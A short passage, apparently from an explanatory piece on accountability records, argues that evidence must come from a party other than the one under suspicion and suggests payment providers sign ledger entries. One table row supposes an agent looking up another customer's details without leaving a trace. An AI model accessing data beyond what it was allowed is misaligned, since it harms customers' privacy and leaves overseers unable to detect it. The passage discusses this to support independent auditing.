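| The agent looked up another customer's details | Reading data may leave no trace in the database |
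| A test takes days or needs equipment that no longer exists | Nobody can easily repeat it |
| A customer disputes the company's account | The customer can't query the company's database |

In each case, the record has to come from someone other than the party under suspicion, however strong its cryptography.

For a large refund, the company could ask the payment provider to sign a dated copy of the ledger entry. This would give the customer evidence of the payment itself, which a receipt for the request doesn't provide. The customer would still rely on the provider but could check its statement against their own bank account.
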